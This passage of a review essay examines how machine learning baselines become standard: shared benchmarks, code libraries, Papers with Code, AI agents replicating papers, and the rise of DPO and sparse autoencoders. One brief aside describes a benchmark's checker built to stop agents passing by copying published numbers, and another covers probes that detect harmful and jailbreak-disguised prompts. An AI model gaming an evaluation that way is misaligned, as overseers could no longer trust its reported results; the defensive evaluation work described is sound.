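This list is long, but it leaves out RotPred, VOS and NPOS, which are in Zhang and colleagues' main results. RotPred has an AUROC of 92.7% on near images for CIFAR-10, higher than every method in RankOOD's tables except Outlier Exposure. NPOS has 94.5% on far images for the ImageNet subset, higher than every method in those tables. None of the three would have beaten RankOOD's average AUROC on near images across the three datasets, so RankOOD would still be second on that measure. These comparisons are possible only because the papers used the same benchmark.

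Denipitiyage and colleagues don't report detection results for the full ImageNet. One possible reason is training time. Each pass through that dataset would take their method about 6,856 seconds, so 300 passes would take about 24 days of processor time.

### The case for familiar baselines

Papers are easier to compare when they use the same well-known baselines. Suppose one paper reports that detector A beats maximum softmax probability by three points, and another reports that detector B beats it by five. If both papers used the same test images and measured 88% for that baseline, B is probably better than A, even though nobody has compared them directly. If one paper measured 88% and the other 80%, readers know that the two tests differed in some important way.

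A familiar baseline also gives a field a fixed point from which to measure progress. In early 2021, RobustBench's best model led Madry and colleagues' model by 22 points. That lead is meaningful to researchers because so many of them know the older model, and most would learn much less from a lead over the previous month's best defence.

A baseline can be useful without being strong. Blalock and colleagues recommend random pruning as one baseline and describe it as useful for debugging. If a carefully designed method can't beat random pruning, its code may contain a mistake. Ellington's trivial rule also performs badly by design, but without it nobody could measure how much of a published method's advantage a simple baseline recovered.

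Critics of choosing baselines by custom can accept all of this and still object to papers that include only familiar ones. Beating maximum softmax probability, a method from 2016, doesn't show that a detector is better than the best method available now. Blalock and colleagues' experiment with two copies of a network also shows that a shared baseline can't fully correct for differences between tests. Authors can meet both objections by running the familiar baseline alongside the strongest rivals they can find, using the same data and starting model and putting similar effort into tuning each method.

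## Whether code and libraries make methods popular

Running a baseline takes much less work when somebody has already written the code for it. Code may therefore help decide which methods become standard baselines in the first place. The proposed mechanism has five steps:

1. A method's inventors release their code.
2. The maintainers of a library, a software package that lets researchers run methods without writing them from scratch, add the method.
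3. Other researchers can now run the method in minutes instead of days.
4. They include it as a baseline in their own papers.
5. Each of those papers cites it, so it becomes better known and a more likely choice for the next author.

Suppose two detectors are equally good, but only one is in a library. If 100 papers a year propose new detectors, and 30% of them compare with the library detector but only 5% with the other, the library detector will gain 150 citations in five years and the other will gain 25.

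### Released code often doesn't run

Many researchers now release code. According to *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023), the share of papers with code at major machine learning, robotics and control conferences at least doubled between 2016 and 2021. But in *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet found that the share fell in 2025 at all five leading AI conferences they studied, and that the decline began in 2023 at two of them.

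Released code doesn't make a method easy to run. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected defences against adversarial examples for *AutoAdvExBench*. They used automatic filters to cut 612,495 preprints from the preceding ten years to 1,652 that might propose a defence, then manually selected 211 that definitely did, had public code and differed enough from one another. They could get the code working for only 46 of the 211 (22%).

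Most of the failures occurred because the code relied on outdated libraries, or because nobody had documented how to install the software it needed or how to train a new model. Carlini and colleagues spent a few hours trying, and they stress that a failure doesn't mean the paper is wrong. But an author with a deadline might not try for any longer, and would then give up on using almost four in five of these defences as baselines.

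The drop from 1,652 papers to 211 is a poor measure of how many defences lack code. The larger number includes papers that weren't about defences, and Carlini and colleagues deliberately left out near-duplicates, such as minor variants of adversarial training.

Code can also stop working without anyone changing it. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers and found that researchers used "reproducible" for eight concerns. One is maintainability, or whether the same code keeps producing the same results as the software around it changes. Machine learning researchers have moved between several major frameworks in little more than a decade, so a defence from 2017 may need software that few people still use. Library maintainers can keep updating old methods long after the inventors have stopped, which gives the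 methods in a library a growing advantage over those left out.

Code that runs may still not do what the paper describes. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to check 100 randomly chosen papers with experiments. The system retrieved code for 87 of them, but it found the code behind every result it traced for only eight. It also reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or differences between the paper's description and the code. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% of them incorrect. Missing scripts matter less to someone who only wants the method as a baseline, but a difference between the described method and the released one could change the baseline's score.

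### PyOD and the choice of what to test

PyOD, a Python library for anomaly detection, gives many detectors the same interface. A researcher can prepare a table of data once, then train each detector and read its scores with the same few commands. Adding another detector to a comparison takes little more than a line of code and the time to run it.

Bouman and colleagues call the PyOD library popular, and 27 of the 32 algorithms in the 2023 version of their study came from it. A library can therefore influence which methods researchers test independently, as well as which ones they use as baselines. Libraries for training language models on human preferences could have a similar influence on alignment research.

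However, PyOD didn't completely determine which methods Bouman and colleagues tested. They took extended isolation forest, which PyOD didn't offer, from its inventors' package, and it came first in the final version. They also wrote code for ODIN, a nearest-neighbour method unrelated to the OOD detector of the same name.

Being in the library wasn't enough to get a method into the comparison either. Bouman and colleagues left out two PyOD methods, LOCI and ROD, because their time or memory use grows with the cube of the number of rows, and a third, SOS, because its memory use grows with the square. One of the study's datasets has 286,048 rows, and storing one eight-byte number for every pair of them would take about 650 gigabytes. None of the three methods had done notably well on the datasets small enough to test them on, so leaving them out probably didn't hide a strong method.

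Bouman and colleagues also contributed a lower-memory version of one detector to the library and were preparing to submit ODIN. A method can thus enter a library because researchers have already tested it, which reverses part of the proposed sequence. Maintainers may also prioritize methods that are already famous, in which case citations would lead to library adoption as well as result from it.

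Researchers' use of one another's code is very uneven. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet looked at which repositories, or online code collections, other projects acknowledged, and found that the top 20% received 81.5% of all acknowledgements. Many of the most acknowledged repositories were for foundation models with public weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Builders of new methods therefore start from a small set of shared code, and methods that work easily with it take less effort to try.

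Shared code can also spread bad settings. Raff and colleagues describe a method for assigning several labels to one item. Researchers who adapted it to a new task kept the settings from the old task, and later papers used this convenient but untuned implementation as a baseline, which made the method look weak. When another team tuned it properly, none of the later methods beat it.

### Papers with Code

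For several years, researchers could find code and results on the website Papers with Code. *Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code of Top Artificial Intelligence Conference Papers* (2022) describes how the site linked papers to their code and sorted them by research topic, with benchmarks for each. An author looking for baselines could see which methods had the highest scores and which of those had code. This may have helped good but obscure methods, because the site's tables ranked methods by score. But a method without code or an entry in the tables was harder to find.

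Meta, which owned the site, closed it in 2025. Some of the information is now spread across other sites. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, has pages for individual papers, and its *Instructions & Tutorial for Authors* explains how authors can claim theirs. RobustBench and OpenOOD record results under common rules, but each covers one field. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an annual event for retesting published work, is now an official track at NeurIPS, with 16 accepted papers this year. Its website still links to Papers with Code for the challenges of 2020 to 2022.

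### Whether papers with code are cited more

In most of the fields studied, papers with code are cited more. Raff found this in a partly hand-picked sample of machine learning papers. Raff's statistical model controlled for whether Raff could reproduce each paper, so the link with code wasn't just a side effect of reproducibility. However, the model explained only 31% of the variation in citations.

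In their 2024 survey, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues cite this study and a later one by Obadage, Rajtmajer and Wu as evidence that code sharing correlates with citations. They also observe that very few researchers have studied the incentives for rigorous work. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, who found the more than twofold citation gap mentioned earlier, analyzed far more papers, but they describe their analysis as correlational.

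A similar gap exists in computer graphics. *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020) examined 374 papers from three years. Among those from 2014, papers with code or a runnable program had a median of 67 citations, compared with 43 for the others.

*Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026) reports that papers with code had more citations than papers without, after adjusting for age. Before the adjustment, the median was three citations for papers with code and five for papers without. The papers with code were younger, at 1.8 years old on average compared with 2.4, so they had had less time to accumulate citations.

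*What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* reports that the most cited 1% of NeurIPS papers consistently had code. This is evidence that code increases citations only if less cited papers had code less often. If 70% of all papers had code, for example, most highly cited papers would have it even if code made no difference.

The last step of the mechanism may also fail, because people may use a method more without citing it more. Someone who runs a detector from PyOD, for example, might cite only the library and not the paper that introduced the detector.

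### Three explanations for the citation gap

Available code may lead to more citations. But good methods may also be more likely to have code, since inventors who trust their results have less to fear from letting others check them, and outsiders are more likely to reimplement a method that works. The weak correlation that Gardner and colleagues found between the accuracy of biology software and the number of changes to its code fits this explanation, but it also fits the idea that continued work on the code made the software more accurate.

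Well-resourced groups might produce both code and highly cited papers. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (2025) estimates that each additional author is associated with about 8% more citations, and with a further 4% if that author contributed code, after accounting for the paper's age. A large team has more people to write and tidy up software, and more people to present the work and cite it later. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet list three common reasons for not releasing code, two of which are shortages of labour (nobody had time to clean it up, or its developer had left).

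Their third reason is that companies want to keep code private, so well-funded groups don't always share it. In the graphics study, 31.3% of papers involving industry provided code or a program, compared with 45.4% of purely academic papers. If industry groups are generally better funded, this counts against the simplest version of the resources explanation.

Reputation is harder to rule out. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) found that medical imaging papers using public data had 60.8% more citations a year than those using only private data, even after grouping papers by whether they released code and whether they were free to read. Its authors were surprised by the size of the gap, and couldn't adjust for how well known the researchers behind each paper were.

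The explanations predict different results in more careful comparisons:

| Comparison | If code brings citations | If good methods attract code | If resources produce both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same paper before and after a late code release | Citations rise | Little change | Little change |
| Methods with equal scores in independent tests | Those with code are cited more | The gap mostly disappears | Those with code are cited more |
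| Papers from the same group | Those with code are cited more | Those with code are cited more | The gap mostly disappears |

Papers whose code came out well after publication may be the most practical place to start measuring whether code increases citations. Suppose a paper receives 10 citations in the year before its authors release the code and 18 in the year after. If similar papers without code went from 10 to 14 over the same period, the release might account for four of the eight extra citations. Researchers would also need to check whether the paper's citations were already rising before the release, because authors may release code when they notice interest growing.

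An experiment would be more convincing. A funder could offer a software engineer to a random half of the research groups that want help packaging their code, then compare the two halves' citations a few years later. Library maintainers with a long list of requested methods could add them in random order, which would separate the effect of being in a library from the effect of already being popular.

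The closure of Papers with Code is a rougher test, because it affected strong and weak methods at the same time. If the site led authors to choose certain baselines, those methods should have lost more citations after it closed than similar methods that also had a public ranking elsewhere. But code sharing also fell in 2025, and AI agents were getting better at writing code, so the effect of the closure would be hard to isolate.

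### When AI agents write the missing code

Missing code should matter less if an AI agent can rebuild a method from its paper, and agents have improved quickly at this. In April 2025, *PaperBench* reported that AI models did not yet outperform people with PhDs in machine learning at replicating AI research. By August 2026, Hughes had trained a fairly small model that outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it hadn't seen in training (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*).

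Some agents can now reproduce results from only a paper's text and data. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026), a coding agent worked on four papers in twelve runs. According to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, it matched all 158 results it had set out to reproduce, though the numerical agreement varied between runs. In social science, *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that agents without the original code got the direction of the effect right in 75% to 91% of the estimates they reproduced. The strongest models matched more than 40% of their estimates and standard errors exactly after rounding.

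A larger test in machine learning found that released code still made a big difference. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers and sorted them by what the authors had released. For each paper, an agent had to reproduce one result that supported the main claim. A separate model checked the logs and outputs so an agent couldn't pass by copying the published number.

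| What the authors had released | Share of papers at the conference | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 44% | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 13% | 15% |

The shares come from an automatic check of 687 papers. The remaining 10% either had no experiments or needed something the agents couldn't get. Of the four agents tested, the strongest overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 41% with everything available to 12% without code. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the best available agents would probably do better.

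The gap may not be entirely due to the missing code. The agents didn't attempt the same papers with and without code, and papers released without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code, but judged success differently and could spend far longer on each paper.

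Agents make attempts cheap. The average run in *RECLAIM* cost $12.21, including computing time. At that price, trying to rebuild 20 baselines without code would cost about $244 and, at a 15% success rate, would yield three working ones. Failed runs used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so the agents often gave up or finished early when they could have kept checking.

In the summer of 2026, participants in a public event, Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), used coding agents to test papers from a leading machine learning conference, with a special prize for the best negative result. According to a summary of Abid, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266, or 12%. Many other attempts were inconclusive, partly because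 code or data was missing. Different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, and reviewers overturned some of the supposed refutations.

AI agents do very well when only the central part of the code is missing. For the FrontierCS 2 test, researchers at Berkeley deleted the code for the main contribution of each of 48 computer science papers but left the rest of the repository in place. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a replacement that beat the original in 28 cases. In OOD detection, an agent would similarly only have to add the detector, because OpenOOD already supplies the images, classifiers and scoring. In a field without a shared benchmark, the agent would have to rebuild much more.

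Agents may also bring slow methods back into comparisons. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied a language model to 4,452 published packages of code and data. For 496 articles, the model made a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy. Similar improvements could make some anomaly detectors practical on larger tables, although a tenfold gain wouldn't help much if running time grows with the cube of the number of rows.

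A badly rebuilt baseline could be worse than none, because it would make the new method look better than it is. The most common mistake in *RECLAIM*, made in 63 of 400 runs, was writing a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents that succeeded first checked their code against a published figure, then ran the full experiment. Authors who use an agent to rebuild a rival's method can require the same check before they report the method's score.

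## Which alignment techniques get studied, and why

Alignment techniques are methods meant to make an AI system behave as people intend. Two popular ones are direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices between answers, and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into more readable parts. Both are easy to take up because others have released the code, data or trained models a newcomer needs. DPO has performed fairly well compared with its many variants, while sparse autoencoders have often performed worse than much simpler methods.

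### From human feedback to DPO

The older way to train a language model on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe its usual three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers.
2. People choose between pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer people choose.
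3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to earn higher scores. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

The reward model treats each choice as partly random. If two answers have rewards *r*(1) and *r*(2), the probability that someone prefers the first is exp(*r*(1)) / [exp(*r*(1)) + exp(*r*(2))]. With rewards of 2 and 1, this probability is 73%.

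DPO skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about the third stage. The model that earns the most reward, after the penalty, gives an answer *y* the probability

π(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where π_ref(*y*) is the answer's probability under the starting model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

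*r*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*

*Z* is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is impractical. But it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, and it cancels out when people compare them. The model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward. If people preferred answer *w* to answer *l*, the DPO loss for that pair is

-log σ(β[log(π(*w*)/π_ref(*w*)) - log(π(*l*)/π_ref(*l*))])

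where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + exp(-*u*)). Training lowers this loss over many pairs.

Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer a probability of 2% and the other answer 4%. Before training, the expression in square brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training raises the preferred answer to 4% and lowers the other to 2%, the expression becomes log 4, or 1.386. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

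The loss would be the same if the preferred answer had fallen to 1% and the other to 0.5%, because only the relative change counts. The lost probability would then go to answers that nobody had compared. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this problem "preference displacement". It says the practical effect is not well known, but may be a reason why methods that generate new answers during training can outperform DPO.

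### Software and data for DPO

To run DPO, a researcher needs a set of preference pairs, a model and a frozen copy of that model. DPO doesn't require training a reward model, and it avoids the slow step of having the model write new answers during training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, recommends PPO only to people who can afford four to eight times the training cost.

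Public data also make DPO easier to study. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, calls DPO the most widely adopted method of its kind and uses it partly because many open datasets suit it.

The software is just as easy to get. TRL, Hugging Face's open library for further training of pretrained language models, has more than 75 methods and about 3 million downloads a month, according to *TRL v1.0* (2026). DPO is in its stable core, which other projects can rely on not to change without warning. KTO and ORPO, two of DPO's competitors, were still experimental when version 1.0 came out. Hugging Face moves methods into the stable core based on how much people use them relative to the work of maintaining them. A popular method therefore gets better support, which makes it easier to use and probably more popular.

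Hugging Face also compared TRL with eight other libraries. Five of the nine offered preference training without reinforcement learning. All five included DPO, and two offered no other such method.

### Dozens of variants

Researchers have proposed many changes to the DPO loss. Some of the best known are:

- IPO, which replaces the loss with a squared one to reduce overfitting;
- KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs;
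- ORPO, which combines preference training with fine-tuning on good answers;
- SimPO, which drops the frozen copy of the model and adjusts for the length of each answer.

New papers still use DPO as a baseline. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) used five baselines in its controlled experiments, all versions of DPO. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) took its model and training data from the SimPO paper's setup and reported a win rate of 25.15% for its method on one benchmark, compared with 24.60% for DPO. On a benchmark of harder prompts, its lead was 3.7 points.

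Other papers keep DPO as a fixed part of the experiment. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) changes which pairs the model learns from but keeps the loss unchanged, so that any improvement must come from the pairs. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) first tried IPO, KTO, ORPO and CPO on two Amazon review-writing tasks. None consistently beat DPO, so the researchers used DPO for the rest of their work.

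### DPO against reinforcement learning

"Direct Preference Optimization" tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. It reported that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did, and was at least as good at summarising and at single-turn dialogue.

A year later, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. PPO beat DPO in all of the paper's dialogue and programming experiments. The paper also identified details that PPO needs to do well, such as large batches of training examples, so some earlier comparisons may have tested a poorly tuned PPO.

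Xu and colleagues illustrate DPO's weakness with a model that has three possible answers. The starting model gives A and B a probability of 50% each and never gives C. The data contain one comparison, in which A beat B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum as soon as B's probability is zero, even if A has only 10% and C has 90%. PPO can't produce this result, because its penalty rules out any answer that the starting model never gives.

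Better preference data may matter more than the choice between DPO and PPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%.

### Twenty losses under one protocol

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the most direct test of the variants. Li trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each, using the same software and data, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

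DPO averaged 49.8%. Of the 19 alternatives, 11 averaged higher and 8 lower, but none was significantly better than DPO after Li corrected for multiple comparisons. ORPO had the highest average, at 53.9%. SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse than DPO.

Li's result is good evidence that the variants don't bring large improvements, but weak evidence against small ones. Scores typically varied by about two points between runs of the same method. With five runs each, a variant would need a true lead of about seven points for an 80% chance of passing Li's test. Li also used default settings for each method, and tuning might have helped some of them.

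The ranking depended heavily on the size of the model. The table gives GSM8K scores from a separate set of runs.

| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.0% | Not tested |

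The five methods tested at both sizes rank in nearly opposite orders on the small and larger models (rank correlation -0.9). A researcher who picked the best method on the small model would have ended up with one of the worst on the larger one. This may help explain why *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as the default choice, while Li found it the worst of the 20 on a small model.

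Much of the reversal came from how the answers were formatted. The main score counts an answer only if the model writes it in the expected form. Under a more flexible rule, SimPO's lead over ordinary fine-tuning on the larger model shrinks from 9.4 points to about 0.6. The methods also barely differed on tasks the models hadn't been trained for. On a harder mathematics test, the small models scored within 0.54 points of one another.

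Li's study covers one family of models, and its preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at mathematics problems, not from people. It provides little evidence about which method makes a model safer. But all of its roughly 240 training runs together used only about $705 of computing, so cost does little to justify the lack of similar tests on safety tasks with small models.

### Why DPO became the usual baseline

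DPO is popular partly because it performs well. The original results were good, and researchers who tried its variants have often found no reason to switch. But this doesn't explain why so many papers compare new methods only with DPO and its relatives, when Xu and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO and Li's small model did best with reinforcement learning.

Computing requirements are a more convincing explanation. In Li's study, reinforcement learning needed two graphics processors per run instead of one, and on the small model it took about six times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. An academic group with a few processors can test several versions of DPO with the compute needed for one serious attempt at PPO.

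Xu and colleagues observed in 2024 that ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO, while the best academic results often came from DPO. ChatGPT and Claude both appeared before DPO did, so their developers could not have chosen DPO at first. Limited access to computing power would also produce this split, since PPO needs more computation and large companies could more easily supply it.

Ready-made software is probably part of why DPO gets studied, but it can't be the only reason. In Hugging Face's comparison, eight of the nine libraries supported some kind of reinforcement learning, more than supported DPO. That comparison dates from 2026, though, so it doesn't show what researchers could easily run when DPO was new.

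Convenience alone probably doesn't decide what researchers study, since they have also moved from DPO back towards more demanding methods. Hugging Face describes a shift from PPO to DPO, and then to methods such as GRPO, in which the model again writes answers during training. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check those answers, which removes the need for a learned reward model.

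### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number often responds to many unrelated things, so the list is hard to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns this list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the original from it. A typical version minimises

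‖*x* - *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀

Here *x* is the original list, *x̂* is the rebuilt one, and *z* is the long list in between. The first term measures the error in rebuilding, ‖*z*‖₀ counts the nonzero entries of *z*, and λ sets the penalty for each one.

Researchers call each entry in the long list a feature, and ideally each feature stands for a single concept. A sentence about a baseball game might activate only a few of 131,000 features, including one for baseball. Another language model can label that feature after reading passages that activate it. Researchers can also steer the original model by raising the feature's value while the model writes, which should make it mention baseball.

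Training a sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so the method might reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. But nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, so researchers have no correct answers to check the results against. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) points out that most earlier studies relied on indirect measures, such as the error in rebuilding the activations. An autoencoder can score better on these measures without becoming more useful.

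### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two practical tasks: detecting whether a text contains a given concept, and steering a model to include the concept in its answers. It used two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in each model.

A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The table gives average results for some of the methods.

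| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a model in words | 92.9% | 0.89 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added parameters | Not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 93.8% | 0.54 |
| Difference-in-means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 94.2% | 0.24 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | Uses the feature with a matching description | 69.5% | 0.17 |
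| Autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | Uses the feature that best separates labelled texts | 91.7% | 0.16 |
| Word counts | Ignores the model and counts words in the text | 91.4% | Not tested |

Bad feature labels explain much of the poor detection. Using labelled examples to choose features raised the autoencoders' AUROC by 22 points, but they still did barely better than counting words, and their steering didn't improve. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas.

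AxBench introduced ReFT-r1, so its result for that method isn't independent. This concern doesn't apply to prompting or difference-in-means, which already existed. The comparison was also uneven because the supervised methods learned from 144 examples of each concept, while the autoencoders trained without labels. That difference matters less to someone who already knows which concept to look for and can have a language model write the examples for a few cents.

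### Probes for 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for tasks where sparse autoencoders might have an advantage. On 113 datasets, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect something from a model's activations. Some probes used ordinary activations and others used autoencoder features. The researchers also made the tasks harder by providing few examples, making one answer rare, mislabelling some of the data, or testing on a different kind of text.

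For most of these tests, they imagined a practitioner who picks whichever probe does best on separate validation data, and checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the final result. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would pick an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. Adding these probes didn't improve overall performance with scarce or unbalanced data either. For mislabelled data and different kinds of text, where validation data would be misleading, they compared the probes directly, and autoencoder probes generally did worse than a standard one.

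One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 in French text. It had responded to the English words rather than the idea of a living room.

Their study also shows how a weak baseline can create an apparent success. When both kinds of probe used only the last piece of each text, the autoencoder probes beat the ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when only the autoencoder probes could use the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes use it too.

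The project post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared when the researchers worked hard on the baseline, even though they had wanted the autoencoders to outperform it.

They also compared eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better in probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. As with the variants of DPO, researchers had put a lot of work into designs that are hard to tell apart in an outside test.

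### Google DeepMind changes course

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team published their own negative results. They had tried to use probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks that the probes hadn't seen in training.

An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. Probes built on a few autoencoder features did nearly as well on familiar prompts but got worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected these probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn irrelevant patterns. To make the comparison fairer, they retrained the autoencoders on chat conversations. This helped, but the ordinary probe still did better.

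The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks. Fixing this helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison slightly understates the autoencoders' usefulness. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in other datasets, but showed that ordinary probes could also find them.

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for now, and suggested that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them. They still expect the method to help explore strange behaviour in models.

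Their conclusion is more convincing because the team had built some of the most widely used autoencoders and had good reason to hope they would work. But it isn't entirely independent of the probing study, because two members of the team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote that paper.

### The case for continuing

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments tested the wrong thing. Marks argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes, so failing to produce them reveals little about how well an autoencoder splits activations. If a method that doesn't involve interpretability performs better, that may mean interpretability in general is less necessary for that task.

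Marks sees more promise in tasks where suitable labelled data don't exist. For example, a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies may rely on gender. Researchers can remove the features related to gender without any examples labelled by gender. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well in that case, which made the result less impressive, but argued that harder cases might not have such an easy solution.

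A member of the DeepMind team replied that no single experiment had changed their mind. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, the known successes were narrow, and they thought good uses would have been easier to find if the method were as powerful as people had hoped. The two sides agreed on quite a lot. Marks accepted that sparse autoencoders are closer to a sophisticated way of grouping data than to a discovery of the model's true concepts, and that people who had hoped for a complete account of how a model works internally should lower their expectations.

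In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut AxBench. They labelled features using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users tag their own posts by topic. A feature that was active in posts tagged "baseball" but rarely in others would get that label. With the best-matched features, steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

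The new labels clearly helped, but the comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher with their labels than with the old ones, possibly because the new labels were simpler. LoRA might have improved too if they had rerun it on the same concepts.

### Why sparse autoencoders attracted so much work

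Researchers preferred sparse autoencoders to the methods that beat them, and low cost can't explain why. Training a sparse autoencoder is a major expense compared with difference-in-means, which takes two averages and a subtraction, or linear probes, which Smith and colleagues describe as cheap.

Released tools removed most of that expense for everyone else. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, and another group published Llama Scope for one of Meta's Llama models. The website Neuronpedia lets people browse the features and their labels. For most topics, Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole experiment within a day on a single machine with high-end processors.

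These tools also influenced which models researchers tested. Wu and colleagues preferred models that already had trained autoencoders, to save money. Gemma Scope included autoencoders for a 27-billion-parameter model but no public list of their concepts, so AxBench tested models only up to 9 billion parameters. Kantamneni and colleagues, Smith and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen also used the 9-billion-parameter model. A flaw specific to that model's autoencoders could therefore have affected all four studies, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model.

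Publicly available autoencoders helped the method's critics as much as its supporters, because outsiders could test it against simple baselines without training their own. A technique without public models might have kept its reputation longer.

The reputation of leading laboratories may also have mattered. Kantamneni and colleagues credit two 2023 papers, one from Anthropic, with inspiring much of the later work. In an earlier progress report, modelled on Anthropic's monthly updates, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. This shows that one laboratory's work influenced another's, but the early results might have persuaded people regardless of who published them.

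Limited access to large models explains why many studies use small open models, but it doesn't explain the choice of method. Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and difference-in-means all require a model's activations, so outsiders can't use any of them on a closed model.

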